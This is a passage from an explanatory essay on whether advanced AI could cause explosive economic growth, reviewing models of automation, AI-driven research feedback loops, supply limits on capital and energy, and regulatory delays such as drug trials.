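In the last row, growth passes 30 per cent a year after about 15 years. The stock of machines and AI workers takes 6.2 years to double, then 5.0, then 4.0, each time a fifth less than before. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into 31 years, so output becomes infinite at that point. In reality, something outside the equations, such as a shortage of land, would end the acceleration first. If the stock grew by 5 per cent a year at first, all these times would be twice as long.

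Growth can accelerate even if investment can't produce every input. Suppose output depends on machines and AI workers raised to a power β, which is below one because land or some other input is fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if β + 0.32 is greater than one, so β must be above 0.68. An economy in which land has an exponent of 0.1 easily meets this condition. But this calculation assumes that land's exponent stays constant however scarce land becomes. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, its share of spending rises as the economy grows, and β falls. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that theory alone can't rule this out.

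### Explosive growth without new ideas

Erdil and Besiroglu also describe two drivers that don't need any acceleration in technology. One is the sheer speed at which the AI workforce could grow, which depends on what an AI worker costs. In their model, growth reaches 30 per cent a year if that cost is below $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Rearranged, this gives

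growth = 30% × s × ($150,000 ÷ cost of an AI worker)^0.7 − depreciation

They start from a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, computing power that cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. With a fifth of output invested and no depreciation, the formula gives growth of 30 per cent. If the brain needs ten times as much computing power, the high end of the estimates they cite, growth falls to 6 per cent. With the original estimate, growth is about 7 per cent if every AI worker also needs a robot, for which they quote an industrial price of about $100,000, although many jobs would not require one.

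Erdil and Besiroglu treat depreciation as negligible, but their cost estimate assumes that a chip runs for three years, so about a third of the AI workforce would need replacing each year. If this is included and other capital loses 5 per cent of its value a year, growth in their model falls from 30 to about 9 per cent. Higher saving or cheaper chips could make up the difference, and they expected the price of computing power to halve about every two and a half years. Their calculation is therefore good evidence that growth could rise well above 2 per cent once AI can do nearly any job, but weak evidence for 30 per cent in particular.

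The other driver is a one-off rise in the level of output that happens quickly. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of tasks in unlimited quantities, and everyone moves to the remaining 10 per cent. Under the version of the weak-link formula in which workers move, output rises 100-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, and 27-fold at Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3. Growth would average at least 30 per cent a year if the 100-fold rise took less than about 18 years, or if the 27-fold rise took less than about 13.

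Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than the other two. It assumes unlimited AI labour, but they estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run perhaps 100 million AI workers at most, fewer than the 165 million people in the US workforce. They also don't know what share of tasks would remain unautomated. If a quarter did, and σ were one-third, output would rise eightfold. They think it quite plausible that growth would then stay below the explosive threshold, though an eightfold rise over 15 years would still average 15 per cent a year.

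When tasks are complementary, most of the gains from automation also come near the end. If AI takes over a constant 1 per cent of today's tasks every year, growth is slow at first and extremely fast when the last bottlenecks disappear. Decades of modest growth would therefore not rule out an explosion later.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a partly statistical answer to the objection that scarce inputs will prevent such growth. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since the agricultural era, and one major new bottleneck, population growth, appeared along the way. From this they calculate a 40 per cent chance that a second will appear before growth rates rise another tenfold. They then lower that figure because they think land and energy leave room for output to grow at least 100-fold, and because present returns to scale seem well above the 0.68 their argument requires. They conclude that production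 bottlenecks are "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth.

The 40 per cent figure comes from a single past bottleneck, so it is hardly more than a guess. At 30 per cent growth, room for a 100-fold rise would also run out in less than 18 years, which is long enough for a burst but not for a lasting new rate. Erdil and Besiroglu give the same "unlikely" verdict on several other objections, including regulation, but the chance that at least one of several unlikely obstacles occurs can be fairly high. They note that some of these objections tend to be right or wrong together, which reduces the problem. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

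### Why growth takes off so early in GATE

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, combines these mechanisms with an account of how developers produce AI. Investment pays for chips and research into better hardware and software. Developers use some of the resulting computing power to train systems that can do a larger share of tasks, and the rest to run AI workers on those tasks. The extra output funds more investment.

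Tasks that AI can't do are weak links in GATE, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. Even so, Epoch AI reports that growth in the default simulation can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year requires automating roughly 50 to 70 per cent of tasks.

Most of this follows from the elasticity of substitution, σ, and the speed of automation. GATE's default σ is 0.61, about twice Jones and Tonetti's. If 30 per cent of tasks become free, workers move and capital keeps up, the weak-link formula gives an economy 2.5 times as large at that value, compared with 1.7 times at a σ of 0.3. Reaching 2.5 times the original size over 15 years means growth of 6 per cent a year, while reaching it in five years means 20 per cent a year.

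GATE reaches high growth so soon because an imaginary "social planner" makes its decisions. The planner invests whatever would make people best off over time and, in the default version, knows what the investment will achieve. GATE has no competing companies, no prices, no shortage of training data and no distinction between physical and mental work. Displaced workers move instantly to other tasks. The planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. In the default simulation, growth reaches 23 per cent in 2027, which Epoch AI itself considers extremely unlikely.

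Epoch AI then added three obstacles: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors don't know how much AI will be able to automate, and workers never change tasks. Growth still reaches 12 per cent a year when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks, and it becomes explosive at around full automation. But even with the first two obstacles, AI investment in 2025 is about 15 per cent of world output in the model, far more than the world actually spent. The cautious version is therefore a much more severe test of weak links and immobile workers than of reluctant investors.

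Some omissions make GATE too pessimistic. For example, technology outside AI never improves in the model, so AI can't speed up research in medicine or materials. GATE is useful evidence that weak links of ordinary strength don't keep growth low when investment is enormous, but much weaker evidence about whether that investment will happen.

### Automating research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the research that GATE leaves out. In the model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

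Growth can accelerate even if no single feedback loop is strong enough to cause this alone. Suppose, in a simplified example, that a 1 per cent improvement in software leads to a further 0.6 per cent through better software research and another 0.5 per cent through the money it brings in. Either effect alone would fade, but together they add 1.1 per cent, more than the original improvement, so progress accelerates. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues base on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years.

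If tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, as in the equation for Y near the start of this section, the threshold for explosive growth is about 13 per cent of tasks. This function has an elasticity of exactly one. If AI does 13 per cent of equally important tasks, those tasks keep 13 per cent of all spending however cheap they become, so further improvements never lose their value. With an elasticity below one, their share of spending shrinks as they get cheaper, and the loops weaken. AI would then have to keep taking over new tasks faster than the old ones lose importance. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode in this case if automation advances fast enough, but no fixed share of automated tasks guarantees it.

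*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), tries to measure whether AI progress would now keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. On their rough calibration, this would require each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported becoming about four times as productive over a period when the company's models gained 16 points. To meet the threshold, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

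Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but that the effect of each point is increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. It is based on the assumption that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of a tenth. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and current progress would already be enough to meet it.

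Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds the same weakness in the data. It separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power. Both have to improve quickly for an intelligence explosion to happen. If AI assistants can't choose good experiments, a laboratory with a million of them will soon have to wait for its human researchers. A single brilliant AI researcher that uses all of the laboratory's chips wouldn't help much either.

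Tadepalli expresses each kind of progress as a return to research, which must exceed one for progress to accelerate. His central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Both returns exceed one in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it only reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

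Even a runaway acceleration in AI research might not raise output much at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. AI could become superb at programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while improving only slowly at running a hospital ward. Benjamin Jones (2025), of Northwestern University, similarly argues that AI's effect on any field of research, from cancer drugs to software, depends on the share of the tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. A field in which researchers wait years for patients to respond to treatment would gain much less than software.

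### Can more thinking replace more computing power?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If good thinking can replace experiments, millions of AI researchers could make rapid progress with today's chips, but otherwise they would mostly be waiting for computing time. Tadepalli's simulations leave this problem out.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that time, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so the two are easy to substitute. But the leading models also grew, and so did the computing power needed for a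 realistic experiment. When Whitfill and Wu allow for this, the estimate falls to −0.10. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a true value of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

A software-only explosion is possible under the high estimate if the returns to research are large enough. Under the low estimate, it would happen only if ideas became so much easier to find that human researchers alone could set it off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

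The available data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. That effectively holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. By that estimate, research used nine times as much computing power as final training, not a third as much, though the two sources may define research differently. The idea behind the low estimate is still reasonable, because some improvements probably only show up in large models.

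Research teams may also become too large to organise. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard models, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. In practice, a billion researchers might not all find useful work to do at once. The article still concludes that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

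More chips would relieve a shortage of computing power, so a slower explosion could draw on hardware as well as software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent, compared with about 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These figures are judgements, not measurements. Producing more chips, the loop Forethought considers most likely to sustain itself, also depends most on building factories.

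### Ten thousand years of acceleration, 150 years of steady growth

People on both sides of the argument appeal to history. The economist Robin Hanson divides the past into eras with very different growth rates, with the world economy doubling roughly every 900 years under farming and every 15 years or so under industry. In 1993 Michael Kremer, who also developed the O-ring model, explained the long acceleration with a loop much like the one in the table's last row, in which better technology fed more people, who then had more ideas. David Roodman fitted an accelerating curve to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years, and its median path becomes infinite around 2047.

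Sceptics point to the United States, where output per person has grown by close to 2 per cent a year for about 150 years. Electricity and computers changed nearly every kind of work during that time without permanently raising the growth rate.

A change in how population responds to income helps reconcile the two records. For most of history, additional output kept more people alive, so the economy in effect produced its own workers. That changed around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report that AI could restore this feedback loop by letting investment produce workers again. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 per cent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

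The long record is good evidence that growth isn't fixed at 2 per cent, and it fits the theory that more workers bring more ideas. But it can't be used to predict when growth would explode. Estimates of output in ancient times are partly guesswork, and economists dispute how well a smooth acceleration fits them. Roodman's date of 2047 comes from extending a curve that the world economy has been below for decades. Some economists also think that institutions such as property rights explain the acceleration better than population size does, in which case adding AI workers would raise growth less.

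The historical acceleration also differed from the one AI would have to produce, because for most of the period the additional output went to additional people and living standards hardly changed. AI systems don't buy food or housing, so GDP would rise only if the existing population consumed or invested far more per person. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this may be harder, but reply that raising everyone to the living standards of the richest people in their country would multiply output many times without any new technology.

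By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines have taken over most of the tasks that people did in US private business in 1950, and growth didn't accelerate. So extensive automation is clearly compatible with steady growth while people still do essential work, which is a narrower claim than sceptics sometimes make. But steady growth also needed ever more researchers. By Bloom's estimate, TFP grows 0.32 per cent for each 1 per cent growth in research effort, so research effort has to double about every 19 years to keep TFP growing at 1.2 per cent. If AI could supply that effort at will, there would be no particular reason for growth to stay at its past rate.

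No economy in the last 150 years could manufacture its own workers, so that history can't show what would happen in one that could. It becomes a worse guide to the next 15 years as the share of tasks that require people approaches zero.

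## How fast capital, energy and factories can be supplied

AI workers run on chips and electricity, so an economy can add them only as fast as it can build chip factories, data centres and power stations. This limit is weak over decades, because the supply of machines is very elastic. If machines earn an unusually high return, investors build more of them until the return falls back to normal. Supply is much less elastic over a few years, because the firms that make machines have limited factories and skilled workers.

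The speed of supply also affects who gains. When a seaside town becomes fashionable, its hotels fill up, room prices double and the extra money goes to people who already own hotels. Ten years later the town has more hotels, and their owners earn an ordinary profit again. Similarly, in standard growth models, once firms have built enough machines, capital earns its usual return and the rest of the gain goes to workers as higher wages.

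### What slow supply does to output and wages

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. Anthropic, which published the paper through its Anthropic Institute, sells AI and so has a stake in the results, though these range from a barely visible effect to mass unemployment among office workers. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to them.

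Like Jones and Tonetti's model, this one divides the economy into tasks, but it sets the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.5 instead of 0.3. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 per cent of workers. Under Hulten's rule, the gain in TFP is approximately labour's share of income multiplied by the share of tasks AI affects, the fraction of that work that uses AI, and the saving per use. In the middle scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent. The saving is measured in logarithms, so 0.45 corresponds to a 57 per cent rise in productivity. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also install more capital.

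| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work that uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that needs no person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
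| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 per cent of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 per cent of all work. In their extreme scenario, this rises to 30 per cent in three and a half years. The median answers in their survey of US adults imply an outcome close to the middle scenario.

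These results assume that when the rental price of capital rises by 1 per cent, the economy supplies 3 per cent more of it. That elasticity is uncertain, so Korinek and colleagues also try other values:

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme: GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Extreme: average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Extreme: capital stock | +33.5% | +56.3% | +67.1% | +82.2% |
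| Extreme: yearly net return to capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Substantial: GDP | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| Substantial: average wage | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |

In the extreme scenario, slow supply halves the GDP gain and turns a 30 per cent rise in average wages into a 9 per cent fall. Wages can fall because workers and the owners of capital have to share the same productivity gain:

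(0.6 × rise in wages) + (0.4 × rise in the rental price of capital) ≈ TFP gain

In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by about 3 per cent. If capital is available without limit at an unchanged price, workers get the whole gain, and wages rise by 3 ÷ 0.6, or about 5 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, the rental price rises by 9.3 per cent, and 0.4 times that is about 3.7 per cent, which is more than the entire gain. Wages therefore fall, because AI has taken over some of the workers' tasks and the machines they need for the rest have become scarce and expensive.

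An elasticity of 3 is probably too high for the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues chose it because firms can build computing capacity in a year or two and finance it worldwide, but they accept that five years of saving at historical rates would imply a lower figure. In their model, the capital stock is worth about three and a half years of GDP. Raising it 56 per cent above its usual path would take additional investment worth about two years of GDP, nearly all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. That is more than half of GDP each year, compared with about 18 per cent for all US private investment now. Even an elasticity of 1 would require additional investment of a third of GDP each year, nearly tripling the current rate.

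Less investment would be needed if AI labour were cheaper than it is in the model. In the extreme scenario, an automated task still costs 45 per cent of what a person would charge for it, before any rise in the price of capital. For many tasks that AI can already do, such as transcription, the cost is far lower. So the investment problem is serious mainly if AI can do a great deal of work but needs a lot of expensive hardware to do it.

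The model leaves out robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also leaves out most of the ways AI could speed up AI research, so better ideas add less than 1 per cent to output even in the extreme scenario. Including either would probably raise growth. Including a financial crisis, or a fall in spending when people lose their jobs, could lower it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some outside reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates what the data already show.

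### Waiting for turbines and chips

Korinek and colleagues treat all capital as a single good, so their model can't show a shortage of one particular machine. Gas turbines are a current example. Data centres need a lot of electricity soon, and many developers want to generate it from gas. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* reports estimates by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that orders reached 110 gigawatts in late 2025, while the world's factories can make only 60 to 70. Wood Mackenzie expects prices in 2027 to be almost triple those in 2019. In *5 year waits and rising costs*, Bobby Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, says that large turbines take more than five years to arrive and that one ordered now would on average start running in 2031.

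Buyers spend most of that time waiting in a queue. GE Vernova has a backlog of 116 GW, Siemens Energy 69 GW and Mitsubishi 35 GW (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). Together, these backlogs amount to more than three years of work for all the world's turbine factories.

Reported waits for gas turbines vary. Mitsubishi Power's regional head cited a wait of five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). A Siemens Energy sales executive said in April that the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026). In June, another Siemens Energy executive told S&P Global that the company was "booked out" until fiscal 2028 and that places for the following two years were filling up quickly.

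Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding, but not fast enough to clear their backlog soon. GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW a year by 2028, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. At that rate, its present backlog would last nearly five years. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) notes that the industry had too much capacity for much of the past decade, which gives managers good reason not to build factories for a boom that may pass. Power stations also need transformers, and the consultancy PwC estimates the wait for large ones at up to four years, according to a news report quoted in the forum thread *Turbine bottleneck*.

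Chips depend on even more specialised equipment. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. After a chip factory is built, its engineers still have to adjust the process until enough of the chips work. The year or two that Korinek and colleagues allow for building computing capacity is therefore reasonable for a data centre whose owner can get chips, but optimistic if the industry first has to build more chip factories.

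### How fast robots and factories could copy themselves

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how quickly an economy could grow if robots could do all physical work, including building more robots, but there were no other new technology. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, such as the electricity and ore that went into aluminium. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and machines.

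If a machine shop's machines can make 60 per cent of another full set in a year, after replacing whatever wears out, the shop can grow by 60 per cent a year. Binder does this calculation for all industries at once and finds the mix of goods, such as steel, machinery and power, that grows fastest. The calculation includes the robots and chips that replace workers, but they are such a small part of the total that growth would hardly change even if they cost ten times as much.

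The table lists the main results, including some from Binder's longer series on the subject. These results measure physical output, which need not grow at the same rate as GDP.

| What doubles | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Output with 2017 methods, if the economy reinvests everything | about 1 year |
| Output with 2017 methods, if people consume half of it | 20 months |
| Output without fossil fuels, if the economy reinvests everything | nearly 2 years |
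| Output with processes redesigned around robots | 4 to 8 months |
| US energy production, starting from today's economy | about 4 years, then about 2 |

The last row is the most useful for the next 15 years. The US economy makes a lot of consumer goods and services but few of the machines that make other machines, so it would first have to change what it produces. Binder simulates this shift in *The AI industrial explosion part 2*. Energy production is the slowest of the essential industries to expand, and at today's operating hours it takes 4.3 years to double. Running every plant day and night reduces this to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays raise it to about four years. If the economy saves only 30 per cent of its output and construction takes a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

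Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which isn't far above rates that countries have already reached. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, a forum post by an engineer, notes that China's electricity production grew by 14.2 per cent a year from 2004 to 2007, fast enough to double in just over five years. South Korea's physical capital stock grew by about 13.2 per cent a year at its fastest. The first doubling is therefore believable if the robots exist, but no large economy has come close to the speed of the later doublings.

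Binder's simulation still makes growth easier than it would be in reality. A planner directs every industry towards growth, and the simulation begins when machines can already do all the work. It also combines the 402 industries into 71, which puts lithography machines in the same category as most other machinery, so a shortage of them couldn't slow the simulated economy, although it could hold up a real one. The results are good evidence that physical production could grow by well over 10 per cent a year after full automation, but much weaker evidence about how long it would take to reach full automation.

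### Land, minerals and energy

Scarce minerals would do little to slow the first few doublings. Mining is only about 1 per cent of US output, so by Hulten's rule, even if its costs doubled, the effect on total output would be small at first. According to Binder, oil is the only resource that would run short, after the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, though burning them on that scale would badly damage the climate.

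Solar power could replace them, but it requires more capital. The energy needed to build panels also limits how fast solar power can grow. If panels take a year to produce the energy used to make them, an economy that runs entirely on them can't keep doubling every few months. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder estimates this time at about 1.6 years for present US solar technology when the tables include all its inputs, and finds that solar power would then hold back growth more than any other industry.

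Land is plentiful at first. By Binder's figures, covering all the land on Earth with an advanced kind of solar panel would supply about 6,000 terawatts. The world now uses 18 terawatts, which would need about 0.3 per cent of the land. But if demand doubled every year, it would need all the land within eight or nine years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a higher ceiling for solar power on Earth, about 3,000 times current energy use, but that allows only about three more doublings.

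Economies can also become less dependent on land. *Explosive growth from substitution* discusses a 2025 study by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, which attributes much of Britain's growth in the Industrial Revolution to this change. Some minerals might also be replaceable. Binder's solar design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, but seawater contains more iodine, and other designs could probably do without caesium.

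### What better design could change

A superintelligence could probably shorten the wait for turbines even if each one took just as long to build. It might get more output from existing factories, or design power stations that use parts with no backlog. For this reason, Binder's estimates in *The AI industrial explosion part 3* leave out order backlogs and count only manufacturing and installation time.

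Better design could also make machines cheaper. The engineer's forum post argues that complex equipment is expensive mostly because it takes so much skilled work to make. A hospital MRI scanner can cost more than $1 million, largely because a few specialists make its magnet in small numbers with rare equipment. The post bases its cost breakdown on answers from an AI model, so the example is only suggestive. But if the argument is right, cheap expert thinking would make the supply of capital more elastic, even before robots were common.

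Construction time is harder to reduce, and it becomes more important as everything else improves. Part 3 uses a simple equation for an economy that reinvests all its output:

growth rate = output per unit of capital × e^(−growth rate × delay)

If a set of machines can make a full copy of itself in a year, and each new machine starts work at once, the stock doubles in about eight months. If each new machine takes a year to install, the stock doubles in about 15 months. A better design that made the machines twice as productive would cut the doubling time to four months without the installation delay, but only to ten months with it.

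Some of the delay comes from processes that intelligence can't do much about. Concrete and furnace linings take time to harden, and a new chip factory takes time to raise the share of its chips that work. Energy savings are also limited, since iron and aluminium producers already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. But these limits leave room for very fast growth. The best builders can now finish a large industrial plant in about six months, although most factories take one to two years.

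Binder's most ambitious design suggests that physical limits may allow energy supply to grow much faster than present practice does. It replaces heavy solar panels with a thin plastic film that only has to last a year. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. It could double in about 16 days, including the effect of having to build the factories that make it. The design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. The estimate also covers only energy, and Binder thinks robots and chips might be harder to multiply.

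The slowest period would probably be the start, when people would still have to build the first robot factories. Turbine makers already report shortages of specialised workers. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and builders, so physical goods would become more expensive at first, and more people might work in factories during the boom. A superintelligence could plan the construction better and train people for it, but until the robots arrived, the pace would still depend on how many electricians were available.

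## Laws, organisations and trust as limits on use

A developer who has the panels, electricians and money for a solar farm may still wait years for permits and then face a lawsuit from the neighbours. Several economists and computer scientists think obstacles like these will affect how fast AI raises output more than the systems' abilities will. On this view, a superintelligence could know how to build the farm or cure a disease long before anyone allowed it to do so.

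### Large sectors where rules restrict output

The economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), examines four large parts of the US economy and finds that technology isn't the main obstacle in any of them. In expensive cities, local land-use rules raise housing costs more than anything else does. Power lines, mines and geothermal plants face years of permits and lawsuits. When Dourado wrote, supersonic flight over land had been banned in the United States for 50 years, and the Biden administration opposed cutting cargo train crews by even one person. In medicine, remote appointments came into modest use only because of the pandemic.

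Media is the exception, because nobody needs a permit to publish. Dourado expected AI to produce a flood of new material, but estimated that the industry makes up perhaps 2 per cent of world output. By Hulten's rule, even a large productivity gain in media would hardly affect total output.

The weak-link formula gives a rough idea of how much such rules could matter. Suppose the rules fix the output of sectors that account for 40 per cent of spending, while AI makes everything else free and unlimited. The economy becomes 1.5 times as large if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, and 2.5 times as large if it is 0.5. Over 15 years, that would add 2.6 to 6.3 percentage points to annual growth. Dourado's warning that stagnation will continue however good AI gets is therefore too strong, but these maximum gains are small for a technology with no limits of its own.

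Rules also obstruct the adjustment that makes automation so valuable in growth models. In the earlier example with a σ of 0.3, free cognitive work made the economy 1.19 times as large without this adjustment, and 2.69 times as large once displaced workers took up other tasks and the capital stock grew in step with output. But if a city allows few new homes, an accountant who retrains as a builder can add little to the housing supply. Some of the rules protect things that GDP leaves out, such as clean air and quiet, so abolishing them would also do harm.

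### Why safety-critical uses spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing a useful product, and changing how people work in order to use it. Faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the other two stages.

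They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complicated models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted in the tests were ones doctors had already found.

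Safety also limits how fast developers can learn from experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, and its lost games harmed no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took over two decades because each round of testing on real roads could only be somewhat larger than the last.

Intelligence doesn't remove this limit, for simple statistical reasons. American drivers are involved in roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To be 95 per cent confident that a driverless car does better, a regulator needs about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would take six years to drive that far. A fleet of 100,000 would take about three weeks, but a cautious regulator won't allow so many cars before it has the evidence. A better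 driver would be more likely to pass the test, but would need just as many miles. Simulations could help, though the regulator would first have to trust them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think reorganisation is slow even where safety matters less. Much of what a company knows is in its employees' heads, and privacy rules may prevent it from sharing the rest with an AI developer. Factory owners likewise needed decades to reorganise their plants around electric motors. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts their points about slow diffusion as good ones, especially for safety-critical work.

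This part of the argument is weaker for a superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately don't consider because they find the usual concept incoherent. It could interview every employee in an afternoon and propose a better way to run the company. Persuading people to accept the plan might take longer, but that would probably be easier to speed up than collecting six years of accident data.

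### A new drug, step by step

A new drug has to pass through several organisations before it helps anybody. This table uses invented times to show what happens when AI speeds up some steps more than others and the rules stay the same.

| Step | What takes the time | Does more intelligence shorten it? | Years now | Years with much better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finding a molecule that works in the laboratory | Yes, greatly | 5 | 0.5 |
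| Trials | Recruiting patients and waiting for results | Partly | 7 | 5 |
| Approval | Officials checking the evidence | Only if the agency changes its procedures | 1 | 1 |
| Reimbursement | Insurers or health services agreeing to pay | Helps with analysis, less with budgets | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical use | Doctors and hospitals changing what they do | Partly | 4 | 3 |
| Total | | | 18 | 10.5 |

Discovery becomes ten times as fast, but the whole process still takes more than half as long as before. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) makes the same point about vaccines, which scientists can already design in a day. He calls the rest of the development time "bureaucratic time", which is partly unfair because a trial also has to wait for the body to respond. But regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, so the later steps can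 go much faster when governments want them to.

AI could make trials more productive even if it couldn't make them much shorter. If half of all candidates succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. More effective drugs also need smaller trials, because the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the size of the benefit. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. But the need to detect rare side effects limits how small trials can be. A trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000.

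Money could be a tighter limit than time. Dourado quotes an estimate that trial costs have risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and blames most of the rise on dysfunction in the industry. If a superintelligence designed 1,000 promising drugs and each needed 1,000 patients, the trials would cost $500 billion at the higher figure and $10 billion at the lower. Reforming trials could therefore matter as much as discovering better drugs.

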